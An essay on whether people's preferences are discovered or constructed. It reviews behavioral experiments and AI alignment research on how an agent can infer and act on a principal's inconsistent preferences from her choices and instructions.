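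A researcher has to vary the practice to find out whether it uncovers preferences or creates them. He could give groups of similar people the same goods but different starting prices, and let them trade until their answers stop changing. The groups should end up with the same answers if they are discovering preferences they already had, but their answers can remain different if practice is creating the preferences, even though everyone has become consistent.

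Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec ran something close to this test in one of their 2003 experiments on coherent arbitrariness. Participants first considered either a low or a high payment for listening to an annoying noise, then bid against others in their group for the chance to be paid to listen. Bids within each group converged over the rounds, but the high-payment groups kept asking for more than the low-payment groups. This fits construction better than discovery. As with the keyboards and wine, though, later studies have generally found weaker effects of starting numbers.

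In the late 1990s and early 2000s, Sugden and his colleagues tested Plott's hypothesis that practice makes people rational, and found that violations of expected utility theory often persisted after repeated, paid experience. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had already objected to the hypothesis on other grounds in 1996, comparing it to a theory of vision that explains illusions but treats accurate sight as needing no explanation. People overestimate distances in fog because they use blur as a cue, and the same cue helps them judge distances correctly on a clear day. Similarly, a psychologist still has to explain how a shopper makes her choices even if they are perfectly consistent.

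### Hard choices and easy ones

*Constructing Stable Preferences* reports three experiments on which kinds of practice make people consistent. In the first, 84 students earned points toward their pay by listening to annoying noises, which were so unfamiliar that the students probably had no settled view of them. Each noise had a loudness, length and number of points.

One group began with 20 hard choices, such as between six seconds at loudness 6 for 0.15 points and six seconds at loudness 7 for 0.40 points. Another group made 20 easy choices between identical noises, one of which earned fewer points. Two more groups made no choices at this stage. One only read descriptions of the noises, and the other also listened to them. Everyone then made 45 choices among ten new noises and rated those noises by dividing 100 points among them.

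All the groups became significantly more consistent as they made more choices, except the one that began with hard choices. For example, students who had only read and listened contradicted their final ratings in 35 percent of their first nine choices and 21 percent of their last nine. Hoeffler and Ariely conclude that the hard choices had already stabilized the preferences of the group that began with them. The evidence is fairly weak, since the groups' total numbers of contradictions didn't differ significantly. The groups differed more clearly in confidence, but in the opposite direction, with students who began with easy choices surer of their preferences than those who began with hard ones. An agent that gave its principal plenty of easy questions might therefore make her more confident without making her more consistent.

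In another of the experiments, 39 students chose 12 times from sets of three microwave ovens and then rated all the ovens. Their choices contradicted their final ratings 60 percent of the time in the first six sets and 49 percent in the last six. Random choices would do so about two-thirds of the time, so the students were barely better than random at first and still far from consistent at the end.

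These results don't show whether practice uncovered the students' preferences. Both experiments measured consistency against ratings from the end of the session, and people's last choices would fit those ratings best even if their preferences had drifted. Hoeffler and Ariely distinguish consolidating a preference from acquiring a taste. A drinker who moves from sweet, light beers to bitter ones has come to want more bitterness, which is different from knowing more precisely how much he wants.

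### Savage changes his mind

The principal will face many of her largest decisions only once or twice, which leaves little room for practice. But she can think them over, and people sometimes change their answers when they do. The classic case is Leonard Savage, a statistician who built a theory of rational choice on a few axioms and then found that he had violated one of them. The economist Maurice Allais had asked him to choose between A and B, and then between C and D. Savage later described the options as a lottery with 100 numbered tickets:

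| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| B | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| C | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| D | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

Like many people, Savage preferred A to B and D to C. But for tickets 1 to 11, the choice between A and B is the same as the choice between C and D. For the other tickets, A pays the same as B, and C the same as D. Under Savage's *sure-thing principle*, people should ignore outcomes that are the same whichever option they choose, so someone who prefers A should also prefer C. Once he saw this, he switched to C and wrote that he had "corrected an error".

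In 1974, Slovic and Tversky tested whether arguments would persuade other people. They had 29 students make hypothetical choices of this kind, read arguments for and against the principle, and choose again. Most students who had violated the principle did so again. Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, report that Humphrey and Kruse found a similar result in 2024 and 2025 with more modern methods. Participants often kept choices that violated an axiom and considered them reasonable.

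### Correcting a mistake or following a rule

The axioms had more support in an experiment by Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), reported in *When Choices Are Mistakes*. They first asked 110 people, mostly undergraduates, whether they would let various rules determine their choices between lotteries. Some rules made whatever choice an axiom, such as transitivity, required, and others reversed an axiom. Participants accepted the rules based on the six standard axioms about 85 percent of the time and the reversed rules about 10 percent of the time.

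Participants then made 33 choices that Nielsen and Rehbeck had picked to provoke violations. Those who had accepted an axiom were no more likely to obey it than those who had not. In the last stage, the computer showed participants each conflict between an axiom they had accepted and the choices they had made. They could change the choices, drop the axiom or leave both alone. Of the 468 violations of the standard axioms, participants changed their choices to fit the axiom in 47 percent, dropped the axiom in 13 percent, and left the conflict in place in 37 percent.

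People changed their choices to fit the axiom in 66 percent of violations of transitivity, but only 34 percent of violations of *independence*, which requires that combining each of two lotteries with the same third lottery doesn't reverse a preference between them. For the rule closest to Savage's principle, the figure was 55 percent, but there were only 22 violations.

Nielsen and Rehbeck call a choice a mistake if the person would not stand by it after understanding that it violated the axiom. Changing the choice could correct an error about an existing preference, but it could also come from a wish to be consistent or deference to the rule. In an online version of the experiment with 500 people, participants changed their choices to fit independence in 31 percent of violations. Those who had accepted the *reverse* of independence changed their choices to fit that rule just as often.

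One participant said that the choices that broke the rule had been the hardest to make, and that they had changed them all to follow the rule. This person may have been using the rule to settle questions they previously had no answer to.

Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalyzed the original data and ran a replication with 451 people. They confirmed that people want to follow the axioms, but found that people treated violations of only two of the six as mistakes. Those two axioms were transitivity and the requirement that someone who picks an option from a set of three should also pick it when one of the other two is removed. They suggest that people may not recognize violations of the more demanding axioms even when someone points them out.

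Herweg and colleagues suspected that the reversed rules had made the standard ones look better than they would on their own, so they left the reversed rules out. They also used lotteries that gave people a reason to violate an axiom. In one pair, both lotteries had the same chance of paying €30, but the worse one had a slightly lower chance of paying €9 instead of nothing. But there was a 20 percent chance that the better lottery would pay nothing while the worse one paid €30. Someone who hates regret might choose the worse lottery to avoid that outcome.

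Participants accepted the four axioms in this experiment only 61 percent of the time. Herweg and colleagues classified a violation as intentional if the person still broke the axiom at the end and declined to let it determine her choices, and as a mistake if she had changed her choices to fit the axiom and accepted it. About 70 percent of the clear cases were intentional. This figure may be too high, because someone who declined an axiom at the start and never bothered to change anything also counted as violating it intentionally.

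Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, used decisions closer to ones a principal might face. They asked 596 Cornell students to make hypothetical investment choices for their retirement, and described some of the investments in more than one way. When a student gave different answers about the same investment, they asked her whether it made sense to choose differently, and let her change one answer, both or neither. For comparison, they also asked students to reconsider pairs of answers that were consistent.

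A group of 237 students took part in two sessions, two to four weeks apart. They revised inconsistent answers 46.0 percent of the time but consistent ones only 1.9 percent of the time, so they weren't just changing answers because someone had asked. Their inconsistencies fell from 22.4 percent of possible cases in their first choices to 8.4 percent by the end of the second session, and their intransitive choices fell from 38.1 to 5.3 percent. However, reflection did not reduce violations of one axiom, which requires people to ignore outcomes that might have happened but didn't.

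Benjamin and colleagues estimate that the variance of random error in the students' choices fell by 70 percent, with no systematic change in their average risk aversion. This is roughly what one would expect if the students had removed noise from attitudes they already held. But individual students' attitudes could have changed without changing the average, and the estimate assumes that each student has a fixed attitude to risk.

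### The inner rational agent

Benjamin and colleagues assume that reconsidered choices are closer to what a person would prefer after full deliberation and without cognitive error. Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Sugden criticized this kind of assumption in 2016. They say many behavioral economists imagine that each person has an *inner rational agent* inside a psychological shell that causes mistakes. On this view, removing the effects of poor attention, faulty reasoning and weak self-control would reveal the inner agent's coherent preferences. Infante and colleagues call this *preference purification*, and argue that nobody has explained why such preferences should exist.

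One of their examples is a cafeteria customer who takes either cake or fruit, depending on which is at the front of the counter. Even with unlimited attention, perfect reasoning and complete self-control, he might still feel more like eating whichever he saw first. That would not be a factual mistake or a failure of willpower, so correcting his errors would not make him prefer the same food in both layouts.

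The philosopher Daniel Hausman replied that economists don't have to believe that an inner agent exists. As Benjamin and colleagues summarize his reply, a purified preference is an account of what matters most to an actual person, which she can affirm or dispute. Hausman adds that relying on such preferences is a problem if nobody can learn about them from what people do. His reply makes the assumption more modest, but it doesn't settle what an adviser should do if the person affirms different accounts on different days.

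Kahneman defended a position between these two in a 2015 email exchange that Sugden later published. He agreed that choices depend on context, but argued that people often know which context they would rather choose in, for example when they are calm and have time to think. He offered the informal observation that people who imagine losing a theater ticket often say they wouldn't buy another, but change their minds after considering what they would do if they had lost the same amount in cash. People who consider the lost cash first say they would buy a ticket in both cases. Kahneman inferred that people trust the broader view of their money more.

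Kahneman didn't think this always works. When people saw that they had answered the two versions of the disease problem differently, they were "dumbfounded", and neither answer seemed more truly theirs. Sugden replied that a stable view about which context is best is a kind of hidden preference, and he doubted that people have one as often as Kahneman supposed. They agreed that the question is largely empirical. A principal who sees two of her conflicting answers side by side may recognize one as what she really thinks, but if she doesn't, her agent has no basis for treating either as the error.

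People often have no complete and stable ranking of what they want. Hill (2008) argues in *The Rationality of Preference Construction (and the Irrationality of Rational Choice)* that this can be perfectly rational. She does accept that it is a mistake to prefer a treatment that cures 80 percent of patients to one that fails to cure 20 percent.

### Different routes to an ideal self

Even if reflection improves a person's preferences, it may not lead to a single result, as the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues in *On the Limits of Idealized Values* (2021). He discusses the view that what a person ought to value depends on what an idealized version of her would value if it knew the relevant facts and had thought everything through. He points out that there are many ways to idealize someone. She might meet the same arguments in a different order, or have different experiences while she thinks,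 and end up with different values. She would then need a reason to follow one ideal self instead of another. She can't choose between them by asking a still more idealized self, because there are many ways to construct that one too. Carlsmith concludes that at some point she may simply have to decide.

This can happen even in a small decision. Suppose the principal prefers a job near her father to a better-paid job, the better-paid job to one with short hours, and the job with short hours to the one near her father. She accepts transitivity, so she has to give up one of these preferences. If she gives up whichever she thinks about last, her final ranking depends on the order in which she considers them:

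| Preference she gives up | Her final ranking |
|---|---|
| Short hours over near her father | Near her father, better paid, short hours |
| Near her father over better paid | Better paid, short hours, near her father |
| Better paid over short hours | Short hours, near her father, better paid |

She may hold one of the three preferences less firmly than the others, and careful thought could then reveal which one to drop. If she holds all three equally firmly, the three possible rankings are equally faithful to her original preferences, but each puts a different job first. By the definition Nielsen and Rehbeck use, she would have corrected a mistake whichever preference she dropped.

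## What can an agent infer from a principal's choices and instructions?

A long-horizon agent will rarely see its principal think through a decision. It will see what she books, buys and turns down, and it will have whatever instructions she wrote when she set it up. AI researchers have long tried to infer what a person wants from this kind of record. Their main technique, *inverse reinforcement learning*, searches for a *reward function* (a formula that scores actions and situations) that would explain the person's behavior. Most versions assume that people usually pick whatever scores highest for them and otherwise make random mistakes. Preference reversals are a problem for this assumption because people's answers shift systematically with how they are asked.

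### The same behavior from opposite goals

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, examine what an observer can learn without assuming that people are nearly rational. They divide a person into a reward function R and a *planner* p, which is whatever procedure turns what she wants into what she does. Her behavior is p(R), and the observer sees only the result. Suppose the principal turns down weekend work every time, however much it pays. At least three accounts fit:

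| What she wants | How she decides | What she does |
|---|---|---|
| Free weekends | Takes the option she wants most | Turns down weekend work |
| To work every weekend | Takes the option she wants least | Turns down weekend work |
| Nothing in particular | Turns down weekend work whatever she wants | Turns down weekend work |

All three predict her next answer perfectly, but they differ on what an agent should do for her. If the first is right, the agent should decline weekend work. If the second is right, it should accept as much as it can find, and if the third is right, either choice is fine. Watching her for longer won't show which is right. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what she would do in every situation, and they show that any reward function still fits her behavior if we pair it with a suitable planner. So whatever the agent does, its loss will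 be at least half the worst possible loss under some reward function that fits her behavior.

Two of these accounts look absurd, and the usual way to rule out absurd explanations is to prefer simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. A program that contains any account of the principal can compute her behavior from it, and a few more lines will produce a planner that generates this behavior whatever she wants. The account in the third row is therefore never much longer than the shortest one that fits. A sensible account is probably much longer, because it has to specify all her biases, such as how much an irrelevant number changes her price for chocolate and for wine. Reversing both the goal and the procedure, as in the second row, adds little more than two minus signs. So a preference for simplicity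 can't separate a sensible account from its opposite, and it tends to favor the empty account in the third row over both.

They prove that the empty and reversed accounts are simple, given a programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly. They argue, but don't prove, that the sensible account is longer. They conclude that the observer needs *normative assumptions*, meaning beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake, which the observer can't get from behavior alone. People evidently share many such assumptions, since they take it for granted that a friend who avoids weekend work doesn't want to do it.

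Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, suggest that an AI system could assume people make sensible use of limited time and mental effort, and give more weight to decisions they had thought about for longer. This would probably rule out the second and third rows. Armstrong and Mindermann had considered similar ideas and thought they would be extremely difficult to apply in practice. In either case, the agent has to make the assumption before it can interpret the evidence.

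### Which answers are the mistakes?

Developers are unlikely to build an agent that assumes its principal wants the opposite of what she chooses, but they could much more easily build one that adopts a plausible but wrong account of her errors. In the highway safety problem, psychologists can attribute the gap between choices and matching responses to errors in either task. An agent that attributes it to choosing will correct its principal's choices, while one that attributes it to matching will correct the amounts she names. Two such agents could start from identical records and reach conclusions about her values that differ more than if neither had corrected anything.

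The AI researcher Paul Christiano argues that this kind of decision is the main part of the problem. He describes an "easy" version, in which we have unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. Even then, we don't know how to extract a reasonable approximation of what she wants. A better model of her behavior doesn't help, because a perfect model would only let an AI imitate her. To do better than she does, the AI needs a model of her mistakes, which determines which parts of her behavior to discard.

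Most existing models of human mistakes just add random noise. Christiano thinks this can be good enough for a narrow task like driving from one place to another, but probably not for running a company. He also suspects that cognitive science is more likely to show that the question was badly defined than to answer it. That would match the view that people construct their preferences when asked, in which case the agent would have no underlying values to recover.

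### What happens when an agent pools the evidence

Suppose the principal's choices among jobs imply that a weekly free hour is worth $2,000 a year to her, and her matching answers imply $6,000. The agent assumes that she has one rate and treats every departure from it as noise. Its best estimate is then an average of the two figures, weighted by how many answers came from each method:

| Share of answers from choices | Share from matching | Fitted rate |
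|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | $2,400 |
| 50% | 50% | $4,000 |
| 10% | 90% | $5,600 |

Nothing about the principal differs between these rows. The fitted rate depends on which questions the agent happened to ask.

More data makes this worse in one respect, because the agent becomes more confident in an average of two conflicting answers. Suppose each small batch of questions yields one estimate, and the estimates from each method have a standard deviation of $1,000 around that method's average. If half the estimates come from each method, the standard deviation of all the estimates together is about $2,240. With 20 estimates, the agent will be 95 percent confident that her rate lies between about $3,000 and $5,000. With 2,000 estimates, that range narrows to between about $3,900 and $4,100, which excludes both of the figures she gave.

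If an employer offers her one more free hour for $3,000 less pay, an agent that values the hour at $4,000 will accept, but she would have refused if choosing for herself. If the hour costs $5,000, the agent will refuse, although her matching answers imply that she would gladly pay that much.

The agent could instead allow each method to have its own error, so that an answer is her value plus the error of the method. This fits her answers much better, but it leaves two averages to determine three unknown numbers:

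| Her value | Error in choices | Error in matching |
|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | None | $4,000 too high |
| $4,000 | $2,000 too low | $2,000 too high |
| $6,000 | $4,000 too low | None |

These rows all fit equally well, and so would any other value if the errors were adjusted to match. This is an example of Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, with values in dollars. A statistician can get a single answer, $4,000, by assuming that the principal's errors cancel out, but the agent has not learned that they do.

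Keeping the two rates separate lets the agent predict her responses well, using $2,000 when it expects her to choose and $6,000 when it expects her to name a price. But when it has to act without asking her anything, it must still decide which rate to use.

### Showing and telling

An agent might avoid some of this trouble if the principal told it what she wants. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, compared written instructions with past choices as ways of informing an AI agent. They recruited American adults online and analyzed results from 267, after excluding people whose instructions were useless or contained pasted text.

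Each participant first chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs. Two pairs were easy, five were hard, and six tested for the kind of inconsistency that Allais found in Savage's choices. Participants then wrote instructions for an AI that would choose between similar lotteries on their behalf. They had to spend at least a minute on the instructions and could look back at their choices while they wrote. They had reason to take care, because a lottery that the AI chose could determine their bonus. Finally, they made 13 new choices themselves. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5, a language model, predicted these new choices from the participant's first 13, and another predicted them from the instructions.

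| What the AI had to go on | New choices it predicted |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the participant | 65% |
| The participant's written instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that an AI wrote from the 13 choices | 73% |
| The 13 choices | 74% |

The gap between choices and instructions is statistically reliable but small, at less than half a question out of 13. Two past choices matched the instructions if they came from the hard pairs or the pairs that tested for inconsistency. Two easy choices weren't enough, presumably because nearly everyone answers those the same way. A standard economic model of risk aversion, fitted to each person's 13 choices, did about as well as the AI, at 75 percent.

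Ellis and Huang conclude that participants had trouble putting their preferences into words, because an AI could write instructions almost as useful as the choices themselves. Participants' instructions averaged 239 characters, while the AI's averaged 1,546. Instructions helped least with the people who most often made Allais-type choices. Each additional inconsistency of this kind lowered accuracy by about 4 percentage points when predictions were based on instructions, and by under 3 when they were based on choices. These people may have more complicated preferences, which are harder to describe.

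The average also hides differences between people. Choices worked better for 46 percent of participants and instructions for 28 percent, and the rest were tied. People couldn't tell which worked better for them. When Ellis and Huang asked them which agent should act for them, 56 percent of those without a tie picked the more accurate one, which is not reliably better than chance. Most had picked an agent they expected to do at least as well as the other, so their mistakes came mainly from misjudging the agents' accuracy.

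Ellis and Huang also gave AI models both a principal's record and written instructions. The two pointed to different choices in about a quarter of cases. In those cases, Claude followed the written instructions 67 percent of the time, and GPT-5.4 did so 49 percent of the time. So two principals with identical records and instructions could get different decisions because they used different models.

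This experiment is close to the most favorable case for learning from choices. The agent saw a person's choices between pairs of lotteries, then predicted the choices that person made between very similar pairs within the same half hour. It didn't have to predict answers to a different kind of question, let alone choices in another part of life. If participants had priced the new lotteries instead of choosing between them, the casino experiments suggest that their earlier choices would have been a poorer guide. Instructions might then have done relatively better, or they might have failed too.

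### How well people predict themselves

A match rate of 74 percent is hard to judge without knowing how often people would match their own earlier answers. Four of the hard lottery pairs came from a 2017 experiment by Marina Agranov and Pietro Ortoleva, in which a large majority of participants gave varying answers when asked the same questions again. No model could have predicted such answers perfectly, so some of the model's apparent error reflects people's own inconsistency, as with the kidney choices.

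Joon Sung Park and colleagues allowed for this in 2024. They interviewed about 1,000 Americans for two hours each and had a language model use each transcript to answer questions as that person would. The participants also answered the questions themselves, twice, two weeks apart. If someone repeats 80 percent of her own answers and the model matches 68 percent of them, the model scores 68 ÷ 80, or 85 percent. The average score was about 85 percent on the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. On a set of economic games, in which people decide how to share or invest money, a comparable measure gave about 66 percent.

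A model can score well at predicting individuals' choices mostly by predicting what people in general would say. The AI given no information about Ellis and Huang's participants still predicted 65 percent of their choices. Correlations across people are a stricter test, because they show whether a model can tell one person from another. In 2025, a team that included Olivier Toubia built "digital twins" of people from their answers to hundreds of questions, then tested the twins on 19 new studies. The correlation between the twins' answers and their human counterparts' answers averaged only about 0.2. The twins apparently carried over only a little individual information to new questions. Even a strong correlation would show only that the twins ranked people correctly, not that they had anyone's tradeoff rates right.

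It is easier to test whether an agent can act on a known value than whether it can infer one. Mainali, Sureshbabu and colleagues (2025), in *Classical AI vs. LLMs for Decision-Maker Alignment in Health Insurance Choices*, had AI systems choose insurance plans for three invented people, whose risk tolerance the researchers had set at 0, 0.5 and 1. Language models and an older method that looks up similar past cases performed about equally well. Both had a specified risk tolerance to match, which an agent working for a real principal would not have. The studies of insurance and retirement savings also suggest that a single number would not be enough to describe a real person's risk tolerance.

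### Answers with no preference behind them

Companies that build language models face a version of this problem with thousands of people at once. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people rate or compare a model's responses, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the company trains the first model to produce responses that the second would rate highly. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that researchers have put great effort into combining these ratings without first asking whether the ratings express preferences at all. They distinguish four kinds of response:

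- A *non-attitude* is an answer from someone who has no view and answers because the task demands it.
- A *constructed preference* reflects real considerations, but which ones depends on what comes to mind.
- A *measurement artifact* comes from a confusing question or a careless reading.
- A *genuine preference* stays much the same over time and across wordings, and helps predict what the person does.

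People rated similar items inconsistently in two public datasets that use 100-point scales. In PRISM, raters gave scores at least 15 points apart to 20 percent of the nearly identical exchanges they had rated more than once. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100. In PluriHarms, people rated how harmful various requests were. One person gave 100 to a request for instructions on overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls, and 0 to a request for much the same thing in different words.

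Ghafouri and colleagues sorted 44 of the inconsistent cases from PRISM by type and classified 57 percent as non-attitudes and 32 percent as constructed preferences. Because the sample included only inconsistent cases, these percentages don't show how common non-attitudes are among ratings in general. The sorting also depended on judgment. They distinguished non-attitudes from constructed preferences by whether the content gives a person any plausible basis for a view. That criterion largely explains why all the inconsistent ratings of bland content were classified as non-attitudes.

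Rating errors may not cancel out over many raters, even though noisy ratings are usually defended on the assumption that they do. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the raters rated requests about 13 points less harmful on average than the more consistent half did. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the highly inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful flipped for 18.6 percent of requests.

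Ghafouri and colleagues' result shows that many verdicts depended on whose answers the researchers counted, but not that the new verdicts are the right ones. Someone who rates nearly everything at 95 has little room to be inconsistent, so part of the link between consistency and severity may come from the scale itself. Removing inconsistent people also removes their opinions from the group's. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would produce better models.

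An agent with one principal can't average over other people, but it can use the same distinctions. It should ignore the principal's answer if she had no view, and reword the question if she misread it. If she formed her answer on the spot, the considerations she mentioned may be more useful than the number she gave.

Checks for consistency will miss cases where the principal and the agent understand the same word differently. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative and another emotionally supportive, and that each may apply her own meaning consistently. Similarly, the principal might tell her agent every month that she wants a "flexible" job, meaning one that lets her leave early on Fridays, while the agent searches for jobs she can do from home.

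### A principal who is still finding out

People also choose badly because they haven't yet tried the alternatives. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) models a robot that helps someone in this position. A *multi-armed bandit* is a standard problem in which a player repeatedly chooses among slot machines with unknown payouts and tries to earn as much as possible. In the paper's version, the human says which machine she wants and the robot decides which one to play. She then sees the payout, but the robot sees only her requests.

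If she already knows the machines and asks for the best one more often than any other, the robot can play whichever machine she has requested most, and on average it will lose only a limited amount, however long the game lasts. The same rule can fail permanently if she is still learning.

Suppose the principal can work at a shared office, which she knows well, or at home, which she has never tried. Roadworks spoil her first day at home, so she asks for the office from then on. Her agent notices the pattern and books the office every day. Home might have suited her better on most days, but neither of them will find out. She could have made this mistake alone, but the agent adds to it by treating one bad day as a settled preference.

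Chan and colleagues prove that a different rule avoids this. The robot occasionally plays each machine regardless of her request, but less and less often, and otherwise plays the machine she has requested most. In the long run, the rule finds the best machine if she most often requests the one that has paid best so far.

They also find that a person who learns well alone isn't always the easiest to help. Take someone who repeats a choice after a good result and switches after a bad one. By herself she never settles on the best option, since a single bad day sends her elsewhere. But when results are simply good or bad, each of her requests tells the robot exactly how the last one turned out. The robot can keep the tally that she doesn't keep, and the two together can do as well as the best possible player. (A designer might conclude that people should learn to respond in ways that an agent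 can read, which would be a way of changing them to suit the agent.)

The payouts in this model are fixed, and the human learns them through experience. As Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note, this treats changing preferences as learning about an existing structure. That fits the discovered preference hypothesis, and it may suit a choice between working at home and at an office. It suits other choices less well, because trying something can create a taste as well as reveal one. If the principal comes to value solitude after six months at home, the agent can't tell from her requests whether the experience created that preference or revealed it.

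### Ambitious and narrow learning

An agent may not need a complete account of what its principal wants. In *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, an essay on the website Arbital, Christiano contrasts two kinds of learner. An *ambitious* learner tries to find out what its principal wants in the very long run, well enough to keep pursuing it after her death. It might do things over months or years that she would never have thought of. A *narrow* learner finds out what she is currently trying to do, such as arrange an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone, and helps her do it. It corrects only errors she would recognize as errors.

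Christiano doubts that there is a unified "what I want" in many of the cases that the ambitious approach has to cover. The narrow approach can tolerate inconsistent preferences because the agent only has to do as well as the person would and make changes that she would reliably accept as improvements. Christiano also thinks the narrow approach can achieve more than it seems to. People have clear and lasting aims, such as keeping control of the AI systems they use and better understanding what they want, and an AI could pursue these with great ingenuity without knowing their deepest values. It could also help them avoid errors while they work those values out.

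A long-horizon agent falls between the two. Each of its tasks is narrow, but they all draw on the same money and time. Suppose it has learned from past bookings that its principal pays up to $10 to save an hour of flying, and from past appointments that she pays up to $40 to save an hour of travel to a clinic. It refuses a flight that would save three hours for $60, and pays $70 for a clinic that saves two. If she values all hours equally, the agent has spent more of her money to save less time. But if an hour's travel is much worse for her when she is ill, the agent did nothing wrong. It can't distinguish these cases by learning her choices within each domain, because the cases differ in how she compares the domains.

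Zhi-Xuan and colleagues expect most current methods to fail on comparisons of this kind. They accept that a single reward function can work in a limited setting like buying groceries or planning a trip, where people are usually willing to trade quality against cost. But when people give the ratings that companies collect, they judge something specific, such as how well a response follows instructions, rather than what would be good for a person overall. A model that learns from these ratings is therefore unlikely to be a good guide outside the setting where people gave them. Combining many such models doesn't settle how to make tradeoffs between settings.

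Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose to model a decision in three steps. A person evaluates the options by separate standards, combines the evaluations as far as she can, and then decides. A principal who can't combine what is good for her family with what is good for her career may still have to accept one of two jobs by Friday. An agent that saw only her decision would infer a tradeoff rate that she didn't have. It might do better to learn what she counts as good for her family, which could well be steadier than the weight she gives it on a particular day. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suspect that decisions alone may also reveal too little about what she counts as good.

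They conclude from this that a general-purpose assistant should aim to meet the standards of a good assistant rather than target preferences. They think society has to work out those standards collectively. A good assistant doesn't assume that what someone wants in one setting carries over to another. When someone can't compare her options, it helps her understand them without pretending to know which is best.

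This is a sensible description of the role, but the agent still has to make inferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that the assistant must learn each user's preferences. It also has to recognize which choices are hard for her. If it treats too many choices as hard, it will take up too much of her time with questions, and if it treats too few as hard, it will settle matters she would have wanted to think about.

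### Predicting a choice and having the authority to make it

Ellis and Huang count an agent as successful when it picks the lottery that the participant later picks. That is a fair measure of prediction, but a person doesn't always want her agent to choose what she would choose. If she has skipped her last five dental appointments, her agent can predict with some confidence that she will skip the next one. It should not cancel the appointment for that reason, because she may have hired it partly to help her finally go.

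An agent can also have the authority to make a choice without accurately predicting what its principal would choose. A principal can tell her agent to book any flight under $400 without asking, and it may book one she wouldn't have picked. She has decided the time she saves is worth an occasional worse flight. In Chan and colleagues' model, the robot sometimes overrides the human's request so that she can learn about the alternatives. This improves her results in the long run, but a principal who asked for a day at the office and got a day at home could reasonably object that she wasn't consulted.

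People can also give an agent authority for bad reasons, as Ellis and Huang's participants did when they misjudged which agent knew them better. An agent could correct that particular mistake by showing its principal how often its past predictions were right for each kind of decision. The principal would then not let it turn down job offers just because it had a good record with flights.

Even a perfect record of a principal's answers can leave open which answer an agent should act on. Suppose her employer offers her a free hour each week for $3,000 less pay and wants a reply by midnight, while she is on a plane. From her past answers, the agent predicts that she would refuse if she were choosing between the two contracts, but would accept if she first worked out what the hour was worth. Both predictions may be correct. If the agent replies for her, it must decide which to act on, and she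 has never told it how to decide.

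## How can an agent act when the principal's weights are not settled?

An agent that finds its principal using two rates for her time could insist on one. The best argument for doing so is that using two rates can waste her money, whatever she has in mind. Suppose the agent pays $150 for a faster connection that saves her an hour of travel, but refuses to pay $30 for a cleaner who would save her an hour at home. If it booked the slower connection and hired the cleaner instead, she would have just as much free time and $120 more. If the agent misses a swap like this once a month, she loses $1,440 a year.

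The agent can make the swap without knowing what her time is worth, because she loses one hour and gains another. Similar swaps are possible whenever an agent trades the same two goods at different rates in different parts of her life, and it can rule them all out only by using one rate everywhere. The argument doesn't determine the rate, since any figure between $30 and $150 would have led the agent to refuse the faster connection and hire the cleaner. But it gives even someone who makes up each preference on the spot a reason to want global weights.

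The argument holds only if the two hours are interchangeable to her. She might dread airports at night and like cleaning. The swap would then replace an hour of cleaning she doesn't mind with an hour of travel she hates, and $120 might not make up for that. The agent shouldn't decide this by itself, but it can describe the swap and ask whether she wants it. If she understands it and still refuses, avoiding an hour of travel is worth at least $120 more to her than avoiding an hour of housework, so paying different rates for the two isn't a mistake.

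### The price of a year of life

Governments seem to miss the same kind of swap on a much larger scale. *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness* (Tammy Tengs and colleagues, 1995) collected estimates of the cost per year of life saved for 587 measures in the United States. The median was $19,000 for medical measures and $2.8 million for controls on toxic substances. In a follow-up study of 185 measures, Tengs and John Graham estimated that the country could save another 60,200 lives a year by moving the same money to the most cost-effective measures, or save as many lives as before for $31.1 billion less.

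In *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform* (2002), the legal scholar Lisa Heinzerling objected that nobody was spending much of this money. The follow-up study included 90 environmental measures, and the Environmental Protection Agency had put only 11 into effect. No agency had even proposed the most expensive measure on the original list, a control on chloroform from paper mills that would cost $99 billion per year of life saved. Tengs replied that experts she had interviewed said some measures might have been partly in effect without regulation. Heinzerling thought it implausible that companies would adopt such expensive measures voluntarily.

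She also disputed that the money always bought the same good. Controls on toxic substances prevent nonfatal illnesses and protect ecosystems, but a cost per year of life leaves out both benefits. Tengs and Graham also discounted future years by 5 percent annually, so if a measure saved a 35-year-old who lived another 42 years, the last of those years counted as about an eighth of a year. Someone who rejects that discount will calculate quite different costs per year of life for the same measures.

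Heinzerling's objections don't refute the argument for a single rate, but they show how easily people can apply it to savings that don't exist. If an agent cancels an upgrade that its principal was never going to buy, it hasn't freed $150. Some of the apparent price differences may also have been errors. The original list had two estimates for controlling arsenic at glass plants, $2.3 million and $51 million per year of life, because two analysts had studied the same measure.

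### A range instead of a number

Even when two hours are the same good, the principal may not have settled on a rate. In the earlier example, her choices implied that a weekly free hour was worth $2,000 a year to her, while her matching answers implied $6,000. The agent can record that her rate lies somewhere between these figures instead of averaging them. When her employer offered a free hour for $3,000 while she was on a plane, the agent was stuck because the price fell inside that range. It could have accepted at $1,500 or refused at $7,000 without knowing any more about her.

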